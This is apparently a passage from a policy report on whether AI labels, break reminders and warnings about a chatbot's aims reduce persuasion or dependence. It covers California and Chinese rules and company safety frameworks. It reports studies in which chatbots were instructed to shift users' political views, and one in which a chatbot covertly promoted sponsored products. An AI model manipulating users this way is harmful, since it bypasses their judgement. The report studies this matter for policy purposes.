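Separate teams found in preregistered experiments that an AI label does little to reduce how much a written argument changes people's attitudes, so that finding is well supported. It doesn't extend to phone scams or fake videos, where knowing that a voice or face is artificial might make a large difference.

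### Reminders and breaks

Some laws also require notices during long conversations. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires chatbots to remind users the company knows are minors to take a break, and that the chatbot isn't human, at least every three hours of a continuing conversation. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have required regular reminders to all users that the chatbot was artificial. It would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use, but the final law has no such restriction.

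China's rules for humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not ordinary customer service or study tools. According to a full Japanese translation of the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), services must show a prominent notice that the replies come from AI to users who show signs of excessive dependence. They must also give anyone who uses the service continuously a reminder about the time every two hours. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead reads the two-hour rule as applying only to users who seem dependent.

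Reminders that a chatbot isn't human make most sense if people become attached because they forget they are talking to a machine. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute that explanation in a February 2026 opinion paper. According to The Independent, they suggest that some people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or tell everyone at school. For those users, the reminder only repeats a reason they already have for confiding in the chatbot.

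The two researchers also warn that reminders could make isolated people more distressed, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. Someone who has nobody else to talk to may not welcome regular messages that her companion isn't real. This is a plausible argument rather than an experimental result, so the harm is as unconfirmed as the benefit. The researchers call for studies of how reminders affect dependence and how best to word them (Michigan State University, 2026).

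Indirect evidence is mixed. In the German experiment on closeness, people felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI, but they still grew closer to it as they talked. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label didn't make people feel colder towards their chatbot. Each experiment involved only one conversation, so neither is a good guide to how someone would react to the fiftieth reminder from a companion they have had for a year.

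A reminder to take a break could work differently, by interrupting a habit regardless of what the user believes about the chatbot. But it would reach few people. Participants in the joint MIT and OpenAI trial exchanged an average of about 11 messages a day, too few to fill three hours. The reminder would more likely reach teenagers who talk to a companion all evening, who are also the people lawmakers worry about most. A test should therefore recruit heavy users and measure whether they return to other activities or dismiss the message. The claim that reminders or breaks reduce attachment is unconfirmed.

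### Warnings about what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group, which read the chatbot's instructions, shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as the others. The estimated shift was smaller on all 60 policy issues. These participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

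Revealing a hidden aim might help more in practice than it did in the experiment. Everyone in the experiment knew that the chatbot represented "a campaign promoting this policy", so even the group without a notice had a good clue about its purpose. Participants also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages. In real life, a notice like this might make people leave at once, or they might stop reading it after seeing it many times.

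Two other teams have tested warnings. The experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* used a short paragraph warning that AI models can follow instructions to persuade and may present one side of an issue. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some also learned which side the model would take. This extra information made no detectable difference.

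In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) used a more partisan message. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds while staying truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

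| What participants read before the conversation | Study | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| This is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No meaningful change |
| This is an AI, and here are its instructions to persuade you | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About half as much |
| AI models can follow instructions to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 46% less |
| ChatGPT is biased against your party (milder version) | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% less |
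| ChatGPT is biased against your party (stronger version) | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% less |

The exact percentages are less certain than they look. Orchinik and Rand's overall reduction of 48%, which includes the more specific warning, is an average of percentages. In points, the average reduction was about 2, while people without a warning moved an average of 8.4 points towards the AI's side. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a reduction of about a quarter, but that isn't a proper estimate either, because the two averages weight the experiments differently. In the second experiment alone, the general warning's effect was borderline (*p* = 0.053).

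Three separate teams found in preregistered experiments that people were less persuaded by an AI after a warning about its motives or bias. This is good evidence that a warning shown just before a political conversation reduces the conversation's immediate effect. Whether the warning still helps a month later is unconfirmed.

The warnings can also keep people from giving up mistaken beliefs. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT tried to correct a belief that most economists reject. In the control group, 34.4% of participants completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest message. These participants stayed engaged, writing and arguing more. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations, whereas Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust after their neutral warning.

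None of this shows that warnings help people tell honest from dishonest persuasion. In the shopping experiment, many participants who received an explicit warning and saw "Sponsored" labels throughout still failed to identify the products the chatbot was promoting. These results are also weak evidence for AI literacy lessons in schools, because what Orchinik and Rand call a literacy intervention was a paragraph read moments before a conversation, which is very different from a course.

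Legislators have mostly required a kind of notice that doesn't reduce persuasion. The EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsors, is a closer model for a notice that does reduce it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the regulation doesn't cover chatbots. They also note that a company could misstate its chatbot's purpose, so a rule requiring companies to disclose that purpose would need outside audits.

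### Company safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. The companies have disagreed about whether to include persuasion.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the April 2025 version and said it would address it through other means, including its rules against using its products for political campaigning. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, defining it as a model's ability to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but said that the ability was not well enough understood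 to include in its commitments.

Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ. The disagreement is reasonable because chatbots show a strong ability to persuade in survey experiments but have few opportunities to use it in everyday conversations, and a company's conclusion will depend on which evidence it looks at. The claim that AI persuasion could cause severe harm on a large scale is unconfirmed, and a test in which a chatbot persuades paid participants can't confirm it.

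A persuasion test can still be useful as an early warning, especially if it measures behaviour, which DeepMind's definition includes.

### Rules that rest on other grounds

Honesty and consent can justify AI disclosure rules even if disclosure doesn't make people harder to persuade. People have a reason to want to know whether they are talking to a machine, even if the answer won't change their opinion of a tax. Similarly, a patient is entitled to know that a trainee will perform her operation, whether or not knowing helps her recover faster. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result weakens the argument that an AI label prevents manipulation, but not the argument that hiding the AI is deceptive.

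The Commission similarly grounds its ban on manipulation in human dignity and autonomy. On that view, a company wrongs its users when it tries to bypass their judgement, even if the attempt fails. The ban is narrower than this principle because it also requires actual or likely harm.

Protecting children is another reason for regulation. China's rules forbid companies from offering minors a virtual partner or relative, and require a guardian's consent for children under 14 to use other humanlike services. A legislator could support these rules because a 12-year-old can't properly agree to a commercial product that acts as her boyfriend, even without proof that the product makes her lonelier. Adults who disagree about what children may consent to will still disagree about the rules.

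Not every rule can be justified without evidence that it affects users. One clear notice at the start of a conversation is enough to be honest with users, and repeating it every three hours adds little. The main reason to repeat it is to change how users feel or behave. If good trials found that repetition changed neither, there would be little reason left to require it, though honesty would still justify the first notice.

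### How much proof a rule needs

People who want to act early point out that some possible harms are irreversible and that trials take longer than a model stays on the market. Companies also hold most of the data, and they have less reason to look for evidence against their own products if regulators wait for proof before acting.

The case for waiting is that even a useless rule can do harm. A legislature that has required AI labels may believe it has dealt with manipulation and fail to require disclosure of a chatbot's aims. Laws are also hard to repeal, and well-meant measures can hurt people. Reminders, for example, might distress isolated users.

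Both arguments depend on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a rule has a probability *p* of working. If it works, it brings a benefit *B*, and if it doesn't, it imposes a cost *C*. Acting is better on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The level of proof a rule needs depends on how much good and harm it could do. To use invented numbers, suppose a crisis referral message would prevent 19 units of harm if it worked and cause 1 unit of annoyance if it didn't. It would be worth requiring if it had more than a 5% chance of working. A ban on companion chatbots might prevent 10 units of harm if they are damaging, but destroy 10 units of comfort if they aren't, so it would be worth imposing only if the chance that they are damaging is above 50%. In practice, people will dispute the numbers.

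*p* is easy to overestimate because a rule works only if the harm is real and the remedy reduces it. If there is a 50% chance that companion chatbots cause dependence, and a 20% chance that reminders would reduce it, the chance that a reminder rule helps is only 10%. Lawmakers often cite evidence of the harm and assume the remedy works. That assumption fails for AI labels, since chatbots persuade people even when they are labeled as AI.

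The harm from a mistake can also differ within one law. China's rules require a notice when a user seems dependent, and a call to a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life seems to be in danger. A mistaken notice is a nuisance, but a mistaken call could reveal a private conversation to an abusive relative. Deciding when to call therefore requires a much more accurate way of detecting danger, although a user could die if no call is made.

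Early regulation is easier to defend if it also produces evidence about whether it works. SB 243 requires companies to report their crisis referrals to the state each year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. China requires large services to assess their users' ages and hours of use. These figures will show how many people receive a referral or spend all night online, but not what would have happened to them without the rule. Regulators could find out by having companies phase in new reminders in random order, as in the design suggested earlier for teenagers.
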